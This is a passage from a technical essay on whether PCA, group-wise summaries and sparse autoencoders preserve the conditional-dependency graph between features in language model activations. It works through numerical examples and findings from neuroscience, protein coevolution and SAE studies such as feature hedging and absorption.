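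Neurons' outputs are nonlinear, so their covariance matrix can be invertible even when there are more neurons than entries in the stream. But all the neurons in an MLP take their input from the same activation. If there are several times as many neurons as entries, the outputs of all but two will usually determine the activation and hence the outputs of the last two. Once the other outputs are known, neither of those two helps predict the other. Under the strict definition of a dependency graph, almost no neurons would have edges between them, and any partial correlations would arise because linear prediction doesn't capture the exact relationship.

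### Reducing groups separately

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they map the dependencies between regions of the brain. A scan records many small volumes, called voxels, in each region, and researchers often summarise each region by a single number before drawing a graph. *On the Impact of Dimension Reduction on Graphical Structures* (Han, Qiu and colleagues, 2014) examines when this graph matches the whole-region graph, which joins two regions if any voxel in one has an edge to any voxel in the other. The same question arises for language model features that take up several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle.

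This kind of reduction preserves marginal independence, meaning independence without conditioning on anything. If two whole groups are independent, any number computed from the first is independent of any number computed from the second. Summarising each group separately therefore cannot create an edge in a graph of marginal dependencies. It can remove one, but for Gaussian variables this happens only if the two sets of weights exactly cancel the covariance between the groups. This guarantee against new edges requires separate groups. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.1, both readouts used the same activation, and two independent features had correlated readouts.

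Conditional independence can be lost because the summary of the group we condition on omits some of that group's information. For example, if a and b form one group, Y and Z are independent given both a and b, but their partial correlation given the average of a and b is 1/3. The only case Han and colleagues find in which any separate reduction is safe is when the groups have no edges between them.

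*Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2023) gives an example from climate science. Researchers often represent El Niño by a regional average of sea temperatures or by a principal component. The component with the most variance may not be the one that affects another region, so the estimated effect can shrink or vanish. The paper also discusses using whole groups as nodes instead, with independence tests designed for vectors. This avoids choosing a summary, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data.

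### When is a separate reduction safe?

Han and colleagues derive an exact condition for data in which each group reflects one underlying factor. The variables in group i equal Aᵢ times the factor, plus noise with covariance matrix Ψᵢ, where Aᵢ lists how strongly each variable responds. The noise is independent of the factors and of the noise in other groups. If Σ_F is the covariance matrix of the factors, their graph matches the graph of the whole groups if and only if, for every pair i and j,

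(Σ_F⁻¹)ᵢⱼ = 0 exactly when ((Σ_F + Φ)⁻¹)ᵢⱼ = 0

Φ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(Aᵢᵀ Ψᵢ⁻¹ Aᵢ). Each entry is the error variance of the best weighted sum for measuring that group's factor. For ten variables that each respond to the factor with strength 1 and have independent noise of variance 1, the entry is 0.1. The condition therefore requires that adding measurement error to the factors leaves the zeros of their precision matrix in place.

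This condition often fails. Suppose three Gaussian factors have the correlations from the recipe example (0.6, 0.6 and 0.36), so that the second and third have a partial correlation of zero given the first. Adding error of variance 0.1 to each factor raises this partial correlation to 0.04, and adding error of variance 1 raises it to 0.10. The graph over whole groups therefore has an edge that the graph over factors lacks.

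In this case, the graph over the raw variables is arguably the misleading one, because its extra edge comes from imperfect measurement of the first factor. The best weighted sums have the covariance matrix Σ_F + Φ, so they reproduce the graph over whole groups, including the extra edge. A reduction can therefore preserve every dependency in the raw data and still give the wrong graph for the underlying features.

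Han and colleagues also describe two special models in which reduction is safer. In the first, all the groups have the same responses and noise, and the factors satisfy a condition on the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, so the reduction creates no edges. But the condition implies that any two groups without an edge have uncorrelated factors, which excludes pairs that are correlated only through a third group. Those are the pairs for which a dependency graph is most useful.

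Under the second, the latent rotation model, PCA within each group preserves the graph between groups. Each group consists of the same number of independent channels, mixed together by a rotation. Each channel correlates only with its counterparts in other groups, and every set of matching channels has the same pattern of correlations between groups, so the graph for any one set is also the graph for the groups. PCA can recover the channels as long as their variances within a group differ.

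This works only if the researcher takes the same channel from every group, and ordering components by variance doesn't guarantee that. Suppose two groups have two channels each, and matching channels have a correlation of 0.6. The first channel has variance 4 in one group and 1 in the other, and the second channel has the reverse. The leading components then come from different channels, which are independent, so the edge between the groups disappears. Han and colleagues suggest drawing one graph from the first components and another from the second. If the two graphs differ greatly, the model probably doesn't fit. But this check can miss the problem, since both graphs in this example would lack the edge.

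Han and colleagues also tested how much the choice of summary matters. They used brain scans of 478 healthy people, divided into 264 regions, and summarised each region by its median, its first principal component or a factor estimated by maximum likelihood. Between any two of these methods, 15–19% of the edges in one conditional graph were missing from the other, compared with 5–7% for marginal graphs. This fits the theory, although they also estimated the two kinds of graph with different methods, which may account for some of the gap. Nobody knows the true graph, so the comparison measures disagreement between the summaries rather than error. The true error could be larger, because an edge that all three summaries create, or all three lose, doesn't count as a disagreement.

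## Does PCA keep the conditional dependencies?

PCA ranks directions by variance, regardless of which features depend on which. Han and colleagues found only special cases in which running PCA within separate groups preserves the graph between the groups. Interpretability researchers usually run PCA on whole activations instead. This conflicts more directly with preserving conditional dependencies, because PCA discards the directions with the most weight in the precision matrix.

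### Variance and precision

The directions that PCA finds are the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of the covariance matrix Σ. The eigenvalue λ of each one is the variance of the activations along it. Both Σ and its inverse K are sums over the same directions:

Σ = λ₁ v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂ v₂v₂ᵀ + …

K = (1/λ₁) v₁v₁ᵀ + (1/λ₂) v₂v₂ᵀ + …

A direction with variance 100 has a weight of 100 in Σ and 0.01 in K, and a direction with variance 0.01 has the reverse. Keeping the few directions with the highest variance gives the best approximation to Σ for that number of directions, but it leaves out the largest terms of K.

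If a researcher instead draws a Gaussian graph over the component scores, which are the readouts along the kept directions, the graph has no edges, whatever the data. PCA chooses the directions so that their scores are uncorrelated, so the scores' covariance matrix is diagonal, and so is its inverse.

The scores may depend on each other even though they are uncorrelated. Suppose seven activations, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle. The two coordinates have zero correlation, yet knowing one narrows the other to at most two values. An empty graph over the components also doesn't show whether the named features depend on each other. To get a graph over the features, the researcher has to translate the kept components back into them.

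### A chain of three features

The created-edge example is a chain, A–B–C, where B is now the common cause and A and C are its two effects. The diagonal entries of K are 1, the A–B and B–C entries are −0.5, and the A–C entry is 0. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 3.414, 1 and 0.586. The smallest belongs to the direction (1, −1.41, 1)/2, which compares B with its two neighbours. Dropping this direction loses only 11.7% of the total variance, so many researchers would consider the other two components enough. But it accounts for 57% of the sum of K's diagonal entries.

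A and C have no edge between them because the contributions of all three directions to the A–C entry of K add up to zero. In order of decreasing variance, the contributions are 0.07, −0.50 and 0.43. Without the last one, the entry is −0.43.

After the projection, the covariance matrix of A, B and C has rank 2, so it has no inverse. One common substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variance in the kept directions and gives the discarded direction a weight of zero. Another is to add a small constant to the diagonal before inverting, which is equivalent to adding a little independent noise to each feature. The results are below (B–C is the same as A–B by symmetry).

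| | A–B | A–C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all three directions | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, top two directions | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Partial correlation, all three directions | 0.50 | 0 |
| Partial correlation, top two, pseudo-inverse | −0.36 | 0.74 |
| Partial correlation, top two, noise of variance 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.96 |

The ordinary correlations change moderately but keep their signs and order. With the pseudo-inverse, the strongest partial correlation is between the two features that have no edge in the full graph, and the partial correlations for the real edges have the wrong sign. As the added noise shrinks, the A–C partial correlation tends to −1 and the A–B partial correlation tends to +1.

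The limits are ±1 because A + C must equal exactly 1.41 times B, a linear constraint like the one that arises when readouts outnumber dimensions by one. Both substitutes give the discarded direction an arbitrary weight in K, either zero or a very large number. Its true weight was 1.71, which cannot be recovered from the projected data.

A high share of explained variance is therefore not evidence that PCA has preserved the graph of conditional dependencies. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that three components explain over 90% of the variance in a small transformer's residual stream in most of the settings it examined. For comparison, the two components in the chain explain 88%.

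### Protein contacts

Biologists have tested how useful low-variance directions are in proteins, where they can check a graph against a known structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so positions far apart along the chain may touch. A mutation at one such position can be harmful unless the other changes too, so the two positions vary together across related proteins. Direct coupling analysis (DCA) tries to separate these direct dependencies from indirect correlations, and its fastest version does so by inverting the covariance matrix.

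Cocco, Monasson and Weigt (2012), in *From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins*, built a model that can include any subset of the eigenvectors, with PCA and DCA as special cases. They studied three protein families in detail: a trypsin inhibitor (53 positions, 2,143 sequences), a bacterial response regulator (112 positions, 62,074 sequences) and the signalling protein Ras (161 positions, 9,474 sequences). They repeated the main tests on 15 other families. They counted a predicted contact as correct if the two positions were within 8 ångströms of each other in a crystal structure, and considered only pairs at least five positions apart along the chain.

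Each position can hold one of 20 amino acids or a gap, which takes 20 variables to encode, so the trypsin inhibitor has 1,060 variables and 1,060 eigenvectors. After a rescaling that removes differences between single positions, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ contributes to the couplings with weight |1 − 1/λ|, so those with eigenvalues near 1 contribute almost nothing. The eigenvalues for this family run from about 0.1 to about 23, which gives the top principal component a weight of about 0.96 and the component with the least variance a weight of about 9.

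With all 1,060 eigenvectors, 48 of the 50 strongest predicted contacts were correct. With only 128, chosen from both ends of the spectrum by how much each improved the model's fit, 48 were again correct. Reducing the dimension did no harm here because the eigenvectors were not selected by variance. Cocco and colleagues also split a set of 100 eigenvectors by eigenvalue and averaged the results over the 15 other families. The low-eigenvalue ones predicted contacts almost as well as the full set, but accuracy dropped substantially with only the high-eigenvalue ones, which is the case closest to PCA.

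The directions at the two ends of the spectrum also differ in how many variables they involve. In the trypsin inhibitor, the direction with the smallest eigenvalue is concentrated on about two of the 1,060 variables, while the one with the largest is spread over roughly 300. Three of the most concentrated low-eigenvalue directions each correspond to a pair of cysteines joined by a chemical bond, and the protein has exactly three such bonds.

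If two variables with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.9, their difference, scaled to unit length, has variance 0.1. A strong correlation between two variables thus produces a low-variance direction that involves only those two, with opposite signs. Their sum, scaled the same way, has variance 1.9, and no direction confined to two such variables can have variance above 2. An eigenvalue of 23 needs at least 23 variables that move together. This is why high-variance directions describe what large groups of variables have in common, while strong correlations between pairs tend to appear in low-variance directions.

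The top components were interpretable. The first marked positions that hardly vary across the family, which tend to cluster in functionally important regions of the folded protein. The second and third mostly reflected gaps at the two ends of the aligned sequences, an artefact of the alignment. A follow-up, *Selection of sequence motifs and generative Hopfield-Potts models for protein families* (Shimagaki and Weigt, 2019), closely reproduced the statistics of real sequences with only 20–40 fitted patterns. But these patterns were spread over many positions, which limited how well they could predict which pairs of positions are in contact.

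### Are the discarded directions only noise?

One argument for PCA is that low-variance directions are the hardest to estimate, so discarding them may remove more error than information. The statistics partly support this. *SCOPE* (Chen, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) explains that a covariance matrix estimated from a sample overstates the large eigenvalues on average and understates the small ones. Inverting the matrix then magnifies the error in the small ones.

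The effect can be large. Suppose 1,280 independent variables all have variance 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. With 5,120 samples, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result in random matrix theory, implies that the estimated eigenvalues fall between about 0.25 and 2.25. The weights in K then range from 0.44 to 4, and PCA would rank the directions even though they are all equivalent.

Individual entries of the graph are more stable than this range suggests. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) notes that partial correlations vary more from sample to sample than ordinary correlations unless there are many more samples than variables. For independent Gaussian samples of the same 1,280 variables, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.23 with 1,300 samples, compared with 0.03 for an ordinary correlation. With 5,120 samples, the standard errors are 0.016 and 0.014.

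Leaving out directions does help when data are scarce. Cocco and colleagues cut the trypsin alignment to between 10 and 30 sequences. At that size, only about 30% of full DCA's predicted contacts were correct, which is close to random, compared with 70–80% for a model with 16 eigenvectors. With 100 sequences or more, the 16-eigenvector model was less accurate than full DCA. The result for small samples supports dimensionality reduction in general more than it supports PCA, because the 16 eigenvectors were again the ones that most improved the fit, regardless of their variance.

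In neuroscience, *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging* (2014) describes a method for working out which neurons connect to which. The method keeps about 800 principal components when computing partial correlations. That number was chosen using the spectra of networks whose true connections were known, but nobody has such networks for a language model's features.

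Language model researchers can usually collect as many activations as they want, so sampling error is a weaker reason for them to discard directions. With a million independent samples, the estimated eigenvalues in the example above would lie between 0.93 and 1.07. (Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real number needed is larger.)

A network can also use a direction that has low variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network got both right on new inputs, and its last layer read both in the same way. But in the layer before, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the top principal components separated the inputs by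 the easy feature and showed almost no sign of the hard one.

The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so part of it came from the order of learning. A feature's variance can therefore depend on when the network learned the feature, as well as on the feature's importance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, so we should expect PCA of a language model to miss some features that the model relies on.

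### What regularisation repairs

Regularisation adjusts an estimate to make it more stable, usually by introducing some bias. *A comparative study of Gaussian Graphical Model approaches for genomic data* (2011) lists it, along with ridge regression and the pseudo-inverse, as a way to estimate partial correlations when there are more genes than samples. Many regularisation methods pull the estimated eigenvalues towards a common value, which counteracts the excess spread that Chen and colleagues describe. But these methods keep the sample eigenvectors, including any errors in them.

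*A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012) notes that inverting a well-adjusted covariance matrix usually does not give the best estimate of the precision matrix K. Researchers who want a graph should therefore tune the adjustment for K directly.

Mild regularisation of the complete covariance matrix does much less damage than PCA. Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry in the A–B–C chain changes the A–C partial correlation from 0 to 0.02 and the A–B partial correlation from 0.50 to 0.47. Adding 0.5 instead changes them to 0.06 and 0.39. In both cases the false A–C edge is much weaker than the real edges. Regularising after PCA does not repair the damage, as in the last row of the chain's results, because it makes the matrix invertible without restoring the variance in the discarded direction.

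If there are too many conditioning variables, they can be projected onto directions chosen for the pair of features being studied. *Projection-Based Partial Correlation Inference Beyond Sparsity* (2026) looks for a low-dimensional projection of the conditioning variables that preserves one chosen partial correlation, and finds that a single direction is enough under certain conditions. In principle, two directions are always enough, one giving the best linear prediction of each feature from the conditioning variables. Regressing out these two predictions removes everything that regressing out all the variables would. The predictions may have high or low variance, and another pair of features will generally need different ones, so this method does not provide one projection for a whole map.

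### Pictures of concepts

Much of the recent work that applies PCA to language models uses it to display how a model arranges the values of one concept, not to draw a dependency graph. Researchers collect activations from prompts that differ mainly in that concept, such as the day of the week, and plot the top two or three components. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Ages and temperatures followed smooth curves.

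*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" in the same model, with 22 different hours and all seven days. The first component mostly tracked the hour, and the second and third contained the ring of days. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance along the first component, and differences between days accounted for 96% of the variance in the plane of the other two. These figures are informative because PCA always returns directions at right angles but doesn't force them to line up with concepts. The zero correlation between the components is not informative, because PCA guarantees it. The prompts also combined hours and days evenly, so they contain no information about how times and days go together in ordinary text.

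Several conclusions about geometry drawn from the picture also hold in the full activation space. An orthogonal projection never lengthens the distance between two points, so groups that are far apart in the picture are at least as far apart in the full space. Groups that overlap in the picture may still be separate in the full space. Gupta and colleagues also averaged the activations for each day in the full space and found that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visits them in calendar order.

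Even a perfectly regular picture doesn't show which values have edges between them. Suppose each month is a variable with a partial correlation of 0.45 with each neighbouring month and zero with all others. The first principal component raises all twelve months together, and the next two are waves with one peak a year. Plotting each month by its weights in those two waves gives an exact circle in calendar order. But if we keep only these three components, which contain 69% of the variance, and compute partial correlations from the pseudo-inverse, neighbouring months get −0.89 instead of 0.45, and opposite months, such as January and July, get 0.63 instead of zero.

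The circle would also appear if there were no edges between months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced such shapes to how often words occur near each other. If the association between two months depends only on the time between them, the top components are slow waves, and the months form a circle. They proved this for word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on its neighbours in text. Their predictions also matched the internal activations of language models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found ordered circles of months in a two-layer transformer trained only to recall which words had already appeared in a passage.

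In one of their models, Karkada and colleagues assume that words are conditionally independent given the time of year. "December" and "January" then tend to occur together only because both are common in winter. This explanation fits a test on English Wikipedia, in which they deleted all the statistics on months occurring together and the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which is ambiguous). The months' associations with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to reconstruct the circle. Neighbouring months on the circle may therefore have no direct link, just as units and imperatives had none once the recipe feature was known.

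Drawing a curve through the points does not show that the positions between them are meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's answers changed smoothly when they moved an activation from one value of a concept to the next. For the days of the week, Gupta and colleagues found that the smoothness depends on the layer. Moving around the ring produced fairly smooth changes near the model's output, but at layer 2 there was little change near each day and rapid change between days. Activations from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters around the ring after the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

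They also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day. Later hours shifted the activations towards the next day by at most 6 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. But moving an activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane of the ring, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

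## Do sparse autoencoders avoid the problem?

PCA finds at most as many directions as an activation has entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use many more, with only a few active on any one token. This avoids some of the limits of linear projection. But an SAE still omits some features and mixes others together, and in the earlier examples both omission and mixing created and removed edges.

### How an SAE differs from a projection

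For an activation x with d entries, an SAE with m latents computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z is the sparse code and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The expression inside σ is a set of m linear readouts, each with an offset. The function σ then sets the small ones to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes everything below a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The second line is linear again. It adds up the directions of the active latents (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its latent's value. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, often with a penalty on active latents, such as the sum of their values (an L1 penalty).

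Without σ, the code would be a linear function of x, and with more latents than dimensions, its covariance matrix would have no inverse. With σ, only the active latents give linear equations for x, while the inactive ones give inequalities. If x has 1,280 entries and 60 of an SAE's 16,000 latents are active, there are only 60 equations for 1,280 unknowns. Knowing all but two of the latents therefore doesn't generally determine the other two, so a graph over latents can contain information about the data.

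The threshold also makes the step from the model's features to the latents nonlinear, so the Schur complement doesn't describe that step. It still gives the new partial correlations when a researcher drops one latent from a list.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A feature that no latent represents is a hidden variable, and it can create edges just as dropping H did. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, still contains some trace of the missing feature.

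In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using about 247,000 activations. They trained a linear map to predict the error vector from the activation. If an SAE misses a feature's direction, the error contains that feature's contribution, which a linear map can predict. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the SAEs mostly failed to learn some large linear subspaces.

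The remaining, nonlinear part of the error, however, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, provided the average number of active latents stayed the same. SAEs trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable latents. It still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. If the trend holds, a larger dictionary will reduce the number of missing features but leave some of the error.

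Training an SAE on a narrower corpus may reduce the linear part of its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left less linearly predictable error than general-purpose SAEs for the same model. A researcher who wants to map one domain might therefore do better with an SAE trained on that domain.

Some of the error may not matter for predicting the next token. *ScopeSAE* (2026) split its SAE's error into two parts and added each back to the reconstruction. Adding back one part lowered the model's prediction loss by 0.111, while adding back the other raised it by 0.33. But a feature that doesn't help predict the next token can still be a common cause of two latents, so this result doesn't show that the second part is safe to leave out of a dependency graph.

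Unlike most hidden variables, the reconstruction error is available for every token, so a researcher could try regressing it out, but this might remove too much. If an SAE reconstructs a feature at 90% of its true strength, the error contains the other 10%, so regressing out the error could also remove most of the latent's variation.

An SAE is also limited in which features it can leave in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that an optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty. A missing feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while each latent is off. A feature such as "labrador", which is never present without "dog", doesn't meet this condition. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the optimal solution mixes the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even if the two directions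 are at right angles.

### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this kind of mixing "hedging" and show that ordinary correlation can cause it too. They trained an SAE with one latent on activations made from two features with perpendicular directions. The first feature was present 25% of the time.

When the second feature was independent of the first, the latent learned the first feature correctly. When the second feature appeared in 20% of the cases where the first was present, and never otherwise, the latent also included some of the second feature, with about a quarter of the first one's weight. When the second feature was less likely with the first present (10%) than with it absent (20%), the latent included a negative amount of the second. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in either of these correlated cases, because the mixing didn't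 make the latent active more often. The stronger penalty did help when the features had a weak positive correlation and could each occur alone.

This happens because the squared error can be lower when a latent partly rebuilds two features than when it rebuilds one perfectly. If the threshold never cuts off the single latent, the SAE is a projection onto one direction with an offset, so the best direction is the first principal component. In the second experiment, the features have variances of 0.1875 and 0.0475 and a covariance of 0.0375. The first component therefore gives the second feature 0.25 times the weight of the first, which matches the quarter above. Its average squared error is 0.038, compared with 0.048 for rebuilding only the first feature. A very narrow SAE can therefore have the same fault as PCA.

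In a graph, hedging usually makes the effect of a missing feature worse. In the created-edge example, A and B have a correlation of 0.33 once H is gone. If the latents for A and B each also pick up a quarter of H, they become A + 0.25H and B + 0.25H, ignoring the threshold, and their correlation is 0.53. The amount a latent picks up tends to have the same sign as its correlation with the missing feature, so hedging usually strengthens the link that creates the edge.

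Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing the training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

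### Feature absorption

An SAE with enough latents for both features can still fail to separate them when one occurs only with the other. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE with four latents on four features. When the features were independent, it recovered all of them. When one feature could appear only if another, more general one was present, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two feature directions.

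This solution rebuilds the activation just as well with one active latent instead of two. If both features have strength 1, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent along the combined direction needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41.

The same thing happens in language models. The earlier example of "short" comes from an SAE for Gemma-2-2b. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the cosine for the main latent for such words. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the first-letter direction. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect nearly vanished when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. They found absorption in every language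 model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption changes the edges between the latents involved and their edges to other latents. Suppose that "dog" is present on 25% of tokens and "labrador" on a fifth of those tokens. A third feature, "vet", is present on 80% of the tokens with "dog" and 20% of the tokens without it, whether or not the dog is a labrador. After absorption, the "dog" latent is active only for dogs that aren't labradors. The partial correlations between each pair, given the third variable, are as follows.

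| Pair | Features | Latents after absorption |
|---|---|---|
| dog, labrador | 0.34 | −0.25 |
| dog, vet | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| labrador, vet | 0 | 0.31 |

The graph still has an edge between "dog" and "labrador", but with the wrong sign, and it has a new edge between "labrador" and "vet". This graph is correct for the latents, since an active "labrador" latent now also indicates that a dog is present, but it is wrong for the features that the latents appear to represent.

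Better training is unlikely to solve this. Dorrell proves that a feature present only when another is present can't have its own latent in an optimal dictionary, unless the two directions are identical. Absorption and splitting both avoid the conflict by replacing the hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, he tested about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used in training, and none violated his condition. But some pairs violated it on French, German and computer code, often because one latent was active only when another was. The relations between latents can therefore change on unfamiliar text.

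Hedging gets worse in narrower SAEs and absorption gets worse in wider ones, so changing the size of the dictionary doesn't solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the balance between the two and improved several measures of quality, but they don't expect any single setting to remove both.

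Using a simplified model, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) conclude in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that the more often features occur together, the more an SAE with a limited number of active latents gains by combining them. Keeping one feature per latent then means using more active latents or reconstructing activations less accurately. This is bad for dependency graphs because features that often occur together are likely to have edges between them.

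### What the threshold hides

Even a latent that follows a single feature can lose information about it. Suppose three Gaussian variables form a chain, X₁–X₂–X₃, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. X₁ and X₃ then have a correlation of 0.64, which falls to zero once the exact value of X₂ is known.

Now suppose we know only whether X₂ is above its mean. In either case, X₂ still has variance 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. X₁ and X₃ each equal 0.8 times X₂ plus independent noise of variance 0.36, so they have a covariance of 0.64 × 0.363 = 0.233 and variances of 0.593. Their correlation is 0.39. Knowing whether X₂ is above its mean removes less than half of the correlation between X₁ and X₃, so the graph gains an edge between them.

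*A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds in general. Suppose the three variables in a Gaussian chain all depend on each other, and the two ends are independent given the exact value of the middle variable. Then the ends remain dependent given any version of the middle variable sorted into a finite number of categories.

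An SAE latent does better than a yes-or-no variable when it is active, because it gives a strength, but it may do worse when it is inactive. If the latent for X₂ is active only on the highest 2% of X₂'s values, the ends have a correlation of 0.61 on the other 98% of tokens, almost the same as with no information about X₂.

A latent's threshold loses information only if the feature varies below it. A token is either in a recipe or not, so a well-placed threshold loses nothing about that feature. But a text can be more or less formal, and a latent for formality could be inactive across a wide range of values. Researchers generally don't know which kind of feature a latent represents.

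Sun, Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating the correlation between each pair of original variables from how often both exceed their thresholds, then computing the precision matrix from these correlations. But the method assumes that the original variables are Gaussian, apart from a possible rescaling of each one, and features that are absent from most text don't fit this assumption well.

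These errors can also spread. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, a 2026 survey, explains that many methods for finding causal graphs use each test result to decide what to do next, so one wrong result can distort other parts of the graph. It also notes that sorting values into categories can hide weak nonlinear dependencies, so sorting would remove edges as well as create them.

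### Nodes that change between training runs

A graph is hard to check if its nodes change whenever someone retrains the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. An edge needs both of its nodes, so only about 9% of the pairs of features in one SAE would have a counterpart in the other.

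Other SAEs are more stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. It counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction was similar enough, with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction and affected the model's predictions much more than the unstable ones did.

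Taken together, the directions of the unstable latents covered similar subspaces in different runs, which suggests that each SAE uses different coordinates for the same part of activation space. This is a serious problem for a dependency graph because its edges depend on the coordinates, so two SAEs could represent the same information and still give different edges.

Matching latents by direction may not be enough either. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents from different SAEs can have the same direction but never be active on the same token, or have directions at right angles but always be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. The edges of a dependency graph depend on when latents are active and how strongly, so two latents matched by direction may have quite different neighbours.

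Their own method matches whole dictionaries. It weights each latent based on its average squared activation, which they call its energy, and can divide this weight among several latents in the other SAE. In a very small language model, a latent from each of two SAEs responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The first latent seems to correspond to part of the second, so a yes-or-no match would be misleading.

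They also compared SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on three larger models. The strongest latents, which together had half of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the measured difference between training runs, while the weakest, which together had a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. A graph restricted to strong latents should therefore be easier to reproduce, but the latents it leaves out become hidden variables.

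Another option is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much of the variance as an ordinary SAE. This makes the nodes more stable, but a latent that reappears in every run may still result from absorption, since the training objective rewards absorption in every run.

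### What a larger dictionary can separate

Despite these problems, an SAE can separate more features than there are dimensions, which no linear projection can do. Suppose three features have unit-length directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one is present at a time. If the first feature has strength 1, the readouts along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. A linear projection of the plane yields at most two linearly independent readouts, so it can't give each of the three features a readout unaffected by the other two.

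This works because the features don't occur together. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The latents still identify the right features, but at half their true strength. If all three are present at that strength, the activation is zero and every latent is off.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that an SAE can recover every feature under conditions of this kind. Each activation must be a sum of a few features, all with positive strengths that are usually not too small. The features' directions must be nearly at right angles to one another, and no feature may be much rarer than the others. Features must also rarely occur together. For any two features, the fraction of tokens with the first that also have the second must be well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. The proof applies to a simplified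 version of their training method and assumes random feature directions and more latents than features.

The limit on co-occurrence also appeared in their experiments. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the limit, 1/√n, is 0.0625, and the proportion of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. With 16,000 features, the limit would be about 0.008.

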